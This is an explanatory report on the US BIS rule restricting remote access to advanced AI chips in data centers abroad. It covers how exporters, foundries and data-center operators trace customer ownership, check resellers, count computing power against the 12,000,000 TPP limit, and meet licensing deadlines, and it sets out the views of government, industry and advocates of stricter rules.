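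The server maker then has to check that the data center is real and suitable. Twenty of these racks draw roughly 2.7 megawatts, so if the building has only a one-megawatt grid connection, the operator should be able to show that an upgrade is coming. BIS recommends getting a written statement that the user has permission to operate at the site, and visiting the site if possible.

Next, the server maker has to ask about all the operator's customers at the data center, not just those who will use the 20 new racks. BIS words the control in terms of the data center, so if one customer triggers a license requirement, it seems to apply to every covered chip going in, including chips for other customers. If the Portuguese site already rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen, the server maker appears to need a license even if a French hospital will use all the new racks. This is another reason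 for an operator to keep its Chinese customers in a separate, unlinked data center.

Some exporters can stop their inquiries earlier. A data center cannot supply significant compute to anyone if it and any linked sites will have no more than 12,000,000 TPP in total after the delivery. A university buying ten H100 servers for its only computer room is well below that limit. A bank buying a large cluster only for its own use has no outside customers to investigate, but the exporter must still check who owns the bank and whether its stated use is plausible.

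For an operator with outside customers, the exporter can ask for a signed certificate. BIS's 2025 template asks for the parties' names and addresses, the items, the place of installation, the location of each headquarters and ultimate parent, and what the buyer will do with the chips. It also asks the buyer to comply with the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its own customers. To fit § 744.24, the certificate would also need to cover:

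- how much computing power the site and any linked sites supply to restricted-headquarters companies, now and under signed contracts;
- whether those companies use it to run models as well as to train them;
- which of that work, if any, the operator is excluding as a commercial recommender system;
- whether any customer is a reseller.

BIS expects exporters to read certificates critically and notice, for example, a phone number that does not match the customer's stated country. A customer's unwillingness to sign can also be a red flag. A signed certificate supports an exporter's claim that it did not know, but only while the exporter has no good reason to doubt the certificate.

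### How far down the chain to look

The rule "know your customer" now in effect requires an exporter to know its customer's customer too, though the phrase "know thy customer's customer" appears in neither BIS's general guidance nor its 2025 guidance on chips. Even that check can fail to identify the user, because an operator may rent to a reseller, which may in turn rent to other resellers.

Indirect access counts no matter how many resellers are involved, so only the knowledge requirement limits how far the exporter must inquire. The exporter can stop once it has a credible account of who will use the computing power and has resolved any red flags. How much inquiry this takes depends on the business it is supplying.

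If a French carmaker has leased the whole Portuguese site to design cars, the exporter can stop after identifying the carmaker and confirming the lease. If the tenant is a year-old reseller in Dubai that will not name its customers, the exporter has an unresolved red flag. It has to get the names or other convincing evidence about the users, or hold the shipment and apply for a license. If the operator rents chips by the hour to thousands of customers, a list of names would be out of date within days. The exporter would learn more by asking how the operator identifies new customers and how it enforces a limit on the amount each can rent.

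Operators may resist these questions because customer lists are valuable and contracts often require operators to keep them confidential. BIS already suggests using independent auditors to confirm what a data center has said about its facilities. An auditor could also review the customer list and report only whether it includes any restricted-headquarters company and, if so, how many chips that company uses. The exporter would then depend on the auditor's ability to trace who owns each customer, which can be difficult even with full access.

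Many operators order chips before they have customers. When there are no customer contracts to review, an exporter can still ask about letters of intent, sales plans and the investors paying for the site. If the operator raised money by telling investors about demand from Chinese AI companies, the exporter has reason to ask further questions.

The exporter still has obligations after delivery, because servers need repairs, software and spare parts for years, and the EAR prohibit a company from servicing an item when it knows of a violation involving that item. If the server maker's technicians find that the 20 racks are missing from Portugal, or that the operator has started supplying a large Chinese customer without a license, the server maker must resolve the matter before doing any more work on the racks.

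### Owners on the Entity List

In September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organizations own. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 until November 9, 2026. That date has passed, so the rule is in force again unless BIS has extended the suspension. In August 2026, Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) anticipated reinstatement in November. But the suspension was part of a one-year trade truce between the United States and China, so exporters should check for an extension before deciding whether the rule applies.

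BIS used to treat a listed company's subsidiary as a separate company, free of the restrictions unless BIS listed it too. Listed companies could keep creating new affiliates to buy for them, and BIS had to add these to the list one by one, which Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) calls a "whack-a-mole" problem. The affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. The ownership can be direct or indirect, and BIS adds the shares of several listed owners together, as K&L Gates' *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach of Entity List Export Controls* (2025) explains.

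The affiliates rule can cover companies that the headquarters test does not. Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 25 percent of a data-center operator in Singapore, and local investors own the rest. Neither is necessarily its parent, so the operator may not be a restricted-headquarters company. But together they own 55 percent, so an exporter would have to treat the operator as if it were on the Entity List itself.

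The accompanying red flag, No. 29, is stricter than most red flags, which an exporter can resolve with a good explanation. An exporter that knows a foreign party to the transaction has a listed owner must determine what percentage that owner holds. If it cannot, it must get whatever license the owner's listing would require, unless an exception applies. The duty covers parties to the transaction, such as the buyer and the operator. A company that only rents computing power from the operator, and never receives the chips, would not ordinarily be a party.

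It can be hard to find out how much of a buyer is owned by listed parties. In August 2026, Parker Poe wrote that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across different US lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. The foreign direct product rule may require a Taiwanese chip supplier to trace a buyer's owners too.

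### The separate license for five countries

A thorough investigation may not be enough for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The separate license requirement for these countries depends on the destination, not on what the exporter knows, and it also covers transfers within any one of them. An exporter that has visited a Thai operator's data center and confirmed that every customer is Thai still needs a license.

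To use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, an exporter must show that the recipient qualifies, which is different from checking for signs of a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster says the exclusion covers a US-headquartered "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient of the shipment) or "end user". The "or" could matter in Malaysia, where a local company might own servers that a US cloud company uses. The US company's use would qualify the shipment if either role is enough, but the local owner would need a license if BIS looked only at the recipient.

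The exclusion also depends on "certain reporting requirements", which BIS's summary does not specify. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to meet them. The recipient, however, has most of the information. A server maker that ships to a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary will need internal records of what it sent, to whom, and why it concluded that the parent was American.

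The destination license and the remote-access license can apply to the same shipment or separately. These examples assume data centers large enough to exceed the limit:

| Recipient of the chips | Its customers | License |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | Malaysian companies only | Required, because of the destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company | US companies only | Not required, if the sender meets the reporting conditions |
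| Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company | A Beijing company with 1,000 H100s | Required, because of the customer |
| Portuguese operator | European companies only | Not required |
| Portuguese operator | A Beijing company with 1,000 H100s | Required, because of the customer |

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with new license requirements and import restrictions, among other measures. An exporter with a multiyear delivery contract therefore has reason to include a clause that lets it wait for a license if the destination is added to the list.

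### What foundries and packagers must establish about chip designers

A foundry, by contrast, may not know what a chip is for. In 2024, news outlets reported that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made chips for the Chinese designer Sophgo that matched one inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company on the Entity List. The following January, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and packagers.

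These procedures start from a presumption that certain advanced logic chips belong in class 3A090.a and are for data centers. The manufacturer can overcome this presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorized", two categories that BIS trusts more. For other designers, the 2025 rule allowed a foundry or an approved packager to overcome it by confirming, among other things, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a number that large AI chips far exceed.

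The November rule removes some of these alternatives for designers in neither category, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says the change affects designers in destinations where advanced AI chips require a license. Taken literally, this description could now include designers in Singapore and Malaysia, because of the new five-country license. A foundry must therefore find out the designer's status, its location and where its ultimate parent is headquartered before deciding whether a low transistor count will help.

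In a note to one of the general red flags, BIS lets a foundry estimate the number of transistors in a chip by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area. With 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a chip of 400 square millimeters would have 40 billion. The true number is often lower because designers do not pack the whole surface that tightly, so in close cases the foundry can count the transistors in the design file instead. If the foundry knows that several smaller chips will go into one package, it has to add up the transistors in all the ones it makes. Otherwise a designer could divide a large AI processor into smaller chips whose individual counts raised no concern.

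## What a data-center operator must find out about its customers

An exporter asks about a data center's customers before it ships the chips. The operator has to keep track of those customers for as long as it holds the chips, because it signs the rental contracts and sees who wants more computing power. Many operators affected by the November rule are foreign companies with no office in the United States.

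### How a US rule reaches a foreign operator

BIS regulates the advanced chips in a Norwegian company's data center, not its rental contracts as such, so the company may need a license to sell the chips, send them to another country or put them to a new use. If the company starts supplying significant compute to restricted-headquarters companies after the chips arrive, BIS requires a license from the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

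BIS would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no US assets, but it can stop the company's next delivery. An operator that loses its supply keeps its current machines but falls behind as competitors install newer ones. Morgan Lewis (2026) describes the ability to bring in and use advanced chips as a critical factor for data-center projects outside the United States. BIS has also said it will consider Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign companies involved in evading the rule.

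The operator also faces pressure from its suppliers. An exporter that cannot learn who uses a data center has a red flag to resolve, so an operator that knows little about its customers may be unable to buy chips, even if BIS never contacts it.

Congress could give BIS more direct authority over remote chip rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes this new power, which would let BIS write rules for the rental itself, even where no chip had been transferred or put to a different use.

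### What the rule demands, and what is advice

The binding requirement is the license. BIS demands "robust due diligence" in the rule's summary but does not prescribe its form, method or frequency. The summary does not mention audit rights, usage logs or separate buildings.

An operator that does not check its customers therefore needs no license if they all happen to be French companies. But it cannot show an exporter or BIS that they are, and it would not notice if one of them were renting on behalf of someone else.

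It is less clear whether an operator can break the rule unknowingly. If the knowledge condition also applies to later changes in use, as Morrison Foerster's account implies, an operator that checked carefully but was deceived by its reseller has not violated the section. But when BIS explains later changes in use, it does not repeat the condition and says only that the operator needs a license if the data center "starts providing" the computing power. Morrison Foerster's account fits the structure of the control better, because a change in use is one kind of transfer. An operator relying on that account would still need records of its questions and the answers it received.

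BIS's May 2025 recommendations are mostly for exporters, and operators encounter them as questions from their suppliers. Law firms go further. Morrison Foerster tells operators to review their customer checks, compliance procedures and contracts. Greenberg Traurig, writing about chip sales rather than rentals, calls ownership and control checks "essential" and advises companies to identify a customer's parent and its headquarters before shipping. Ignoring a law firm's advice is not a violation, but following it helps an operator answer the questions on which the license depends.

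### Identifying the customer and its ultimate parent

The operator first needs to know which company it is dealing with. A trade name and a credit card are not enough, because a group may have dozens of companies with similar names. The contract should give the customer's legal name, registration number and registered address. The operator also needs to know where the customer's managers work.

A cloud provider with thousands of small accounts does not have to investigate them all equally. It can ask every business customer for its headquarters and ultimate parent, cap the number of chips a new account can use, and do a full check before raising the cap. It still has to add up the small accounts that declare a Chinese parent, in case BIS applies the limit to all such customers together. An individual has no corporate headquarters, but one who asks for 500 H100s is almost certainly renting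 for a company, and the operator should identify that company.

Tracing the parent means moving up one owner at a time until there is no company above. Suppose the customer is a Malaysian company that designs warehouse robots:

1. The Malaysian company register names a holding company in Singapore as the only shareholder.
2. Singapore's register names a company in the British Virgin Islands as the owner of the holding company.
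3. The British Virgin Islands does not generally publish shareholders, so the operator asks the customer for a certified copy of the share register. It names a company in Hangzhou.
4. The Hangzhou company's annual report shows many small shareholders and no controlling one, so it is the ultimate parent.

An operator that ended its inquiry in Singapore would have recorded the wrong answer. Ending it in the British Virgin Islands would have left the operator without an answer, in which case it should not have treated the customer as cleared.

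Some ownership chains do not lead to a single parent with a clear headquarters. If a Saudi company and a Chinese company each own half of a customer, the operator would have to read the shareholders' agreement to see who appoints the chief executive and who prevails in a deadlock. An investment fund registered in the Cayman Islands may have no staff, while a firm in Hong Kong makes all its decisions. BIS would have to decide whether such a fund is headquartered in Hong Kong, and a cautious operator would assume that it is.

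The operator should use the same search to check whether any of the customer's owners are on the Entity List. Parker Poe (2026) reads the affiliates rule as requiring ownership tracing even for cloud-service agreements when the customer is an affiliate of a listed company. This broad reading is more persuasive when the operator also sends the customer software or technical documents than when it only rents out chips.

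### Asking resellers who their users are

When an operator rents to a reseller, the contract and payments identify the reseller but not the people running programs on the chips. § 744.24 covers indirect access, so the operator also has to find out who the reseller's users are.

If the reseller has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, all the computing power the operator supplies to it counts as supplied to a restricted-headquarters company, even if the reseller's users are all in France. If the reseller is based in Singapore or Dubai, the operator needs to know the name and ultimate parent of each of the reseller's large users, and how many chips each can use. If one of those users is another reseller, the operator needs the same information about that reseller's large users.

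Resellers have reason to refuse, because an operator that learned their users' names could approach those users directly. Several arrangements can deal with this:

- The reseller gives the names only to an independent auditor, as an operator can do with its own customer list.
- The contract forbids the reseller to serve restricted-headquarters companies at all, and lets the operator inspect its records.
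- The operator limits the reseller to so few chips that its users cannot take the data center over the limit.

The third arrangement is the strongest because the operator enforces it on its own machines and does not have to take anyone's word, but it also restricts the business most. A contractual ban is easy to agree to, but compliance is hard to verify, so the ban means little without the right to inspect. The operator should also require the reseller to pass the same terms on to any reseller below it.

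A reseller that begins serving a company in Shenzhen might be the "other party making the transfer". The operator could then blame the reseller, but the operator's suppliers would still learn that its chips were serving a large Chinese user. The contract should therefore require the reseller to notify the operator before taking on such a user, while the operator can still apply for a license or refuse.

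### Measuring how much each customer can use

Operators usually bill by the chip-hour, but chip-hour totals do not show whether a customer is over the § 744.24 limit of 12,000,000 TPP. A bill for 360,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month could mean 500 H100s running throughout, which is below the limit, or 1,000 running for 15 days, which is well above it. An operator therefore has to record how many chips each customer can use at the same time, and their type.

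The type of chip matters because a customer may use several generations. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 400 Nvidia H100s and 160 newer B200s. The H100s have 6,332,800 TPP and the B200s have 5,760,000, for a total of 12,092,800. An operator that kept a separate inventory for each model would see no cause for concern in either figure alone.

A quota protects the operator better than a log does. An operator that relies on a log learns that a customer used 800 chips only after supplying significant compute without a license. Scheduling software that refuses every request above 700 chips prevents this. The log is still useful as evidence that the quota worked.

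An operator that leaves commercial recommender systems out of its count can ask the customer to keep that work in a separate account with its own quota, and to state in writing what the account is for. The customer would then have to ask the operator to change the arrangement before moving chips to training a chatbot.

Keeping restricted-headquarters customers apart from the rest, as Morrison Foerster suggests, can also limit the damage from a refused license. If an operator has three unlinked sites and moves all its Chinese customers to one of them, a refusal would stop deliveries to one site instead of three. But if the operator's software sends overflow work from the Chinese customers to the other sites, the operator has a weak case that the sites are not linked.

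### Repeating the checks

An answer that is correct in January can be wrong by June. The customer may grow or be taken over, a reseller may add a user, or the operator may link two sites whose customers it had counted separately.

The operator has to choose its own timetable for new checks. A customer's request for a higher quota is a good time to check again, because the operator can withhold the extra chips until it has an answer. Changes of ownership are harder to catch. A contract can require the customer to report a planned sale, but companies often keep negotiations secret until they sign. The operator also needs the right to cut the customer's quota on the day a sale closes, so it can bring the total below the limit while it applies for a license.

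### The 90 days for existing customers

Some operators were already supplying significant compute to restricted-headquarters companies when the rule appeared. Morrison Foerster reports that, to continue, § 744.24(b)(3) requires them to obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date or "face future export restrictions".

The 90 days end on Wednesday, February 17, 2027, counting November 20, the day after the rule took effect, as the first day.

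*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the period before February 17 as time "to comply", but BIS requires an operator to *obtain* the license by the deadline, not just apply for it. The EAR generally give BIS and the departments it consults up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore still be waiting when the deadline arrives. BIS does not say in its explanation of the rule whether a pending application protects an operator after February 17.

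The grace period covers only services that already existed. An operator that signs its first large Chinese customer in December needs a license before it starts the service. New chips get no grace period either, except under the 30-day clause for shipments already on their way. If an exporter knows that a data center rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing, it needs a license for its next delivery to that data center, even though the operator has until February to get one for the existing rental.

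An operator that does not want to apply for a license can end the service or reduce it below 12,000,000 TPP. The operator should not need a license if all the work above that level is for commercial recommender systems.

The vague phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS would restrict an operator's supply of chips, perhaps by refusing licenses for new ones or adding the operator to the Entity List. BIS does not explicitly order operators to disconnect customers on the ninety-first day. But for a company that plans to replace its chips every few years, the threat of losing its supply may have much the same effect as such an order.

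BIS's May 2026 guidance, which let "bona fide" operators go on using their chips, offers them little protection. The wording that Hogan Lovells quotes limits the promise to the effects of that guidance, so it does not cover later rules. The promise also applies only to operators whose other activities were consistent with the EAR.

### Who applies, and how BIS decides

For existing services, BIS writes that the "data center" must obtain the license, but one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third the cloud business that finds the customers. The cloud business is the natural applicant because it knows the most about the users. The server owner has the most to lose if each company assumes another has applied, so the companies should specify in their contracts which of them will apply.

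BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve one Chinese customer and refuse another. Its stated concerns include weapons development and cyber-espionage, so an application should show what the customer does and how it will use the computing power. BIS may also attach conditions to an approval, such as a maximum number of chips or regular reports.

That is a better prospect than a Chinese-owned operator has when buying chips. In January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips going to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent are in Country Group D:5 or Macau. If that policy still stands, a Beijing company that wants 1,000 H100s in Thailand has a better chance of renting them from an independent Thai operator than of buying them for its own Thai subsidiary. This makes some sense, because an independent operator can refuse the customer or cut it off.

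### Written customer checks in two other US documents

The US government has written down more detailed customer checks for cloud computing twice before.

An exporter seeking case-by-case review under BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau has to give BIS a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures. It also has to list every intended remote user, of any size, that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

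If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify three more things about it:

- It will not give military, weapons-related or Entity List users remote access to the chips.
- It will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user that the license does not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- It will not give those barred users remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

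The third commitment covers the finished model as well as the machines, so selling the model's output to a barred military laboratory would apparently break it. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what exporters certify. Baker McKenzie (2026) advises exporters to collect the customer-check documents and compile the lists of remote users before they apply, and to set up controls against leaks of model weights.

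These conditions do not apply to a Malaysian operator seeking a license under § 744.24, but they are a good indication of what BIS may want in the operator's application: the names of the users, a description of the checks, the physical security of the site and limits on what users may do with their models.

The other document is a proposal that the Commerce Department published on January 29, 2024, for US providers of rented computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers. It aimed mainly to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) explains that each provider would have needed a written customer identification program like a bank's. The program would have recorded a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the internet addresses and times of the customer's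 logins.

The 2024 proposal is also more exact about owners. It would have required a provider to identify every individual who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. This check would find an individual in Shenzhen who owned a Singapore customer, a case that the November rule's headquarters test may miss. It would not replace a search for the ultimate parent, because a subsidiary of a Beijing company with thousands of small shareholders might have no 25 percent owner to report.

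Resellers would have had to run the same checks, and a provider that discovered a reseller was not complying would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would have had to certify their programs every year and keep identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

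| | November rule | January 2026 rule | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Data centers outside the United States | China and Macau | Anywhere a US provider or its reseller rents them out |
| Who collects the information | Exporters, operators and foundries | The exporter, from the recipient | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers |
| Customers of concern | Restricted-headquarters companies | Users tied to eight named places, and barred users from anywhere | All foreign customers |
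| Smallest customer covered | Above 12,000,000 TPP, perhaps in combination with others | No minimum | No minimum for identification |
| Result of finding one | License required | Disclosure to BIS, or no access | Identity checks and, for some AI training, a report |
| Status | In force | In force | No sign of a final rule |

The department took comments on the 2024 proposal until April 29, 2024, and no final version appears to have followed, so cloud providers do not have to comply with it. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. Trump had issued the other, on cyberattacks, in his first term, and he did not revoke it at the same time. A final rule would also cover rentals of chips inside the United States, which § 744.24 does not cover.

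### A worked example in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company operates one data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s, all of which arrived in 2025. It rents 500 of them to the warehouse-robot company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. A Malaysian bank and a university use 1,000 more. In December 2026, a reseller in Singapore asks to rent 400 of the remaining 500 starting January 4. The reseller says its users are "AI start-ups in the region" and declines to name them.

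Each H100 has 15,832 TPP. The operator begins by assuming that all the reseller's users could be restricted-headquarters companies:

| Customer | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Robot company with a parent in Hangzhou | 500 | 7,916,000 |
| Reseller with unnamed users | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Total that may count | 900 | 14,248,800 |
| Most the operator can supply without exceeding the limit | 757 | 11,984,824 |

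The robot company's 500 chips do not trigger the license requirement on their own, and they leave the operator room for 257 more before it reaches the limit. A cautious operator would count all restricted-headquarters customers together. In that case, it must not switch on the 258th chip for the reseller until it has either a credible account of the users or a license.

The operator's next step depends on the reseller's answer. If the reseller shows that its Chinese users can have no more than 200 chips between them, the total that counts is 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP, and the operator can supply all 400 chips as long as it can enforce the 200-chip limit. If the reseller names a Shenzhen company that will use 300 chips, the total is 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, and the operator has to apply for a license and wait. If the reseller still refuses to name anyone, the operator can offer it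 257 chips or turn it away. The operator could also apply to BIS with the information it has, but BIS has little reason to approve unidentified users.

An operator that counted each customer separately would find 500 chips for one and at most 400 for any other, and conclude that it needed no license. Even if counting separately is the right method, that conclusion could be wrong. If the reseller's main user is another subsidiary of the Hangzhou company, the group would have up to 900 chips, and BIS might well treat it as one customer. The operator cannot rule this out without the names of the reseller's users.

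If the reseller had been using its 400 chips since the summer of 2026 and its users were Chinese, the operator would have been above the combined limit before the rule appeared. Section 744.24(b)(3) would then give the operator until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Without one by that date, it would have to take back at least 143 chips from the two customers.

Later the robot company asks for 100 more chips. Granting the request would raise its share to 600 and leave room for 157. An operator that had given the reseller 257 would therefore have to refuse, reduce the reseller's quota or apply. If the operator orders new servers for the bank, its supplier will need the separate license for Malaysia and will also ask about the robot company and the reseller.

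## What the government, industry and advocates of stricter rules say

The Johor operator has to ask a reseller for names that the reseller wants to keep private, and may lose the contract by asking. US officials think that burden is justified to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese AI companies. Lawyers who advise the chip and cloud industries worry that BIS is holding companies responsible for people they have never dealt with. Some members of Congress and policy researchers want the government to have more power than the November rule gives it.

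### The government's case

A model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia is as useful to its developer as one trained on H100s in Shanghai, so a control that blocks sales but allows rentals mostly changes where the chips are located. In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "further aligning" protections on remote access with controls on physical shipment. In the rule, BIS lists what models trained through remote access could support, including better weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

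Renting chips is not quite as good as owning them, because a renter cannot resell them or keep them when the contract ends. BIS seems to accept this, since its review policy is more lenient for rentals than for purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad.

BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform due diligence, but does not explain at length why it chose them. Presumably it did so because the operator signs the contract, receives the payments and decides how many chips a customer can use, and no government agency routinely sees any of this. A government that does not know who has the chips also cannot find out who rents them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to The News International's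 *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

Officials can also argue that the remote-access control does not restrict most trade. BIS says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The knowledge test, the limit of 12,000,000 TPP and the exemption for recommender systems all narrow the control. An exporter that supplies a Norwegian operator with Norwegian customers has to ask some questions but does not need a license.

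This argument does not work for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where a shipment to a local operator needs a license even if all its customers are local. For these countries, the government instead argues that the risk of diversion is too high for it to trust an exporter's own inquiries.

The administration was also divided over how quickly to act. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Tang (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added, "I understand both sides of it." The Commerce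 and Justice departments said in a joint statement that evening that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

That dispute may help explain why BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The authorship matters to companies because they will take their questions about unclear terms to BIS, whose staff will have to interpret a text that other people drafted.

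### Industry's case

Companies and trade associations have until January 19, 2027, to file objections in public docket BIS-2026-0628. The law firms that advise them have already described several of the problems. Morrison Foerster, which expects "major implications for a broad set of industries", suggests that clients consider raising concerns with the agency themselves or through their trade associations. Law firms have some reason to dwell on the difficulties, because their alerts are partly advertisements for their services, but the points Morrison Foerster raises are specific enough to check against the rule.

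One objection is that an exporter has no leverage over people with whom it has no contract. A server maker can refuse to sell to a buyer that won't sign a certificate, but it can't put the same pressure on the buyer's customer or a reseller two contracts further on, yet BIS counts indirect access by any of them. The control also applies to later holders of the chips, so an operator that bought its servers second-hand in 2025 from a seller that has since closed would have to work out its obligations without help from the companies that first exported the servers.

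The government can reasonably answer part of this objection, because an exporter's duty depends on what it knows. A server maker that asked sensible questions and received credible answers does not need a license just because a reseller's user turns out to be in Shenzhen. But the exporter cannot be sure in advance that BIS will agree the questions were sensible. BIS publishes red flags and recommended checks but has not promised that a company that completes the checks is safe from penalties. Banks face similar uncertainty about their customers, though a bank at least holds the account of the person it is checking.

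Industry also has a good case that key terms are unclear. Lawyers cannot yet tell their clients whether the limit on computing power applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. On the day the rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies dealing with the licensing requirements. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) says the Malaysian government asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data-center services to third parties. The question about third parties is central to the rule because these services are most of what a commercial data center sells.

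Better guidance usually comes from conversations between an agency and the companies it regulates, and these had become rarer before the rule appeared. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies on November 9, says the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Powers treats the growing compliance burden as a result of this and proposes steps to keep it manageable. More guidance would address much of the objection about unclear terms without weakening the control, but it would not help an exporter that cannot compel answers from parties it has no relationship with.

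Another argument, which American companies used against the AI Diffusion Rule, is that customers will go elsewhere. In January 2025 the cloud company Oracle warned that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies and hand it to Chinese ones. BIS dropped the rule four months later, amid what Morrison Foerster calls "protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies".

The argument is weaker against § 744.24, because the government doesn't want the sales that the section discourages. If a Beijing company stops renting Nvidia chips in Thailand and uses Chinese ones at home instead, officials would probably count that as a success, at least as long as the Chinese chips are worse. The operator in Thailand also cannot easily switch to Chinese chips to keep the customer, because BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export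 rules.

The five-country license, by contrast, could push away buyers with no Chinese customers, such as a Brazilian university or an Indonesian bank, if they have to wait months for permission and a rival supplier can deliver at once. American cloud companies might benefit, because the exclusion for US-headquartered companies lets their subsidiaries receive chips in Brazil without a license while local competitors wait. Industry is therefore unlikely to agree on the license, since a chip designer loses a sale when a Brazilian operator gives up on a purchase, but an American cloud company may gain the operator's customers.

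### The case for stricter rules

Supporters of tougher controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" and said that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House, had argued for the change in much the same terms that BIS later used. Tang quotes Lawler telling Congress that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", giving it "a real tool to sidestep" them.

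They describe a problem of incentives as well as law. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, calls renting over the cloud a "path of least resistance" for Chinese buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. A smuggler has to move heavy servers across a border and hide them, while a renter needs only an account, a company name and a way to pay.

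With such a customer, a duty based on knowledge can put careful operators at a disadvantage, because the burden on them is immediate and certain, while careless operators are penalized only if they are caught. For example, one operator in Thailand might ask every reseller for its users' names, find a Shenzhen company with 900 H100s, and have to apply for a license or lose the business. Another operator with the same customer might accept a one-line assurance that all the users are "regional" and keep the income. Under the EAR, BIS can treat the second operator's failure to ask as knowledge, so in theory the operator gains nothing by it. In practice, BIS first has to learn that the Shenzhen company is there, then show that the operator ignored warning signs.

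Mandatory identification would remove much of this advantage. If every operator had to record each large customer's name, owners and location, failing to ask would itself be a violation, and BIS could prove it by inspecting the files. Tang writes that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, but in its summary of the rule BIS asks for "robust due diligence" without setting out a procedure. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers came much closer to an identification requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing the Remote Access Security Act would require more know-your-customer checks.

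Mandatory identification also has drawbacks that a knowledge-based duty avoids. It would cover the French carmaker and the German hospital as well as the Shenzhen company, and a small operator would have to keep files on customers who pose no risk. Customers could still satisfy it with a false passport or a shell company. A legislator could exempt orders below a certain number of chips, but users who want to hide would then have a reason to split their orders.

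Inspections could catch some of what paperwork misses. An inspector can compare an operator's customer list with its usage logs, or ask why a reseller with three employees is using 2,000 chips. But the United States has no general right to inspect a Malaysian data center. It needs the consent of the host government or the operator, and BIS's strongest means of getting it is the power to withhold the next license.

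The last proposal is to make chips report their location by exchanging signed messages with a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a chip and a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, unless someone has copied the secret key it uses to sign messages.

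Having chips report their location would help against smuggling but very little against remote access. When a Chinese company rents chips in Johor, the chips are where they should be. A location report could show that an operator had moved some machines to another site, or that 400 chips the operator says are in an unlinked data center are next door to the rest. It would not identify the person logging in. Advocates of stricter rules therefore need measures for both the chip and the customer. Chipmakers have been wary of building further controls into their chips. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that remote kill switches and hidden back doors in its chips would create openings for hackers, although a chip can report its location without either.

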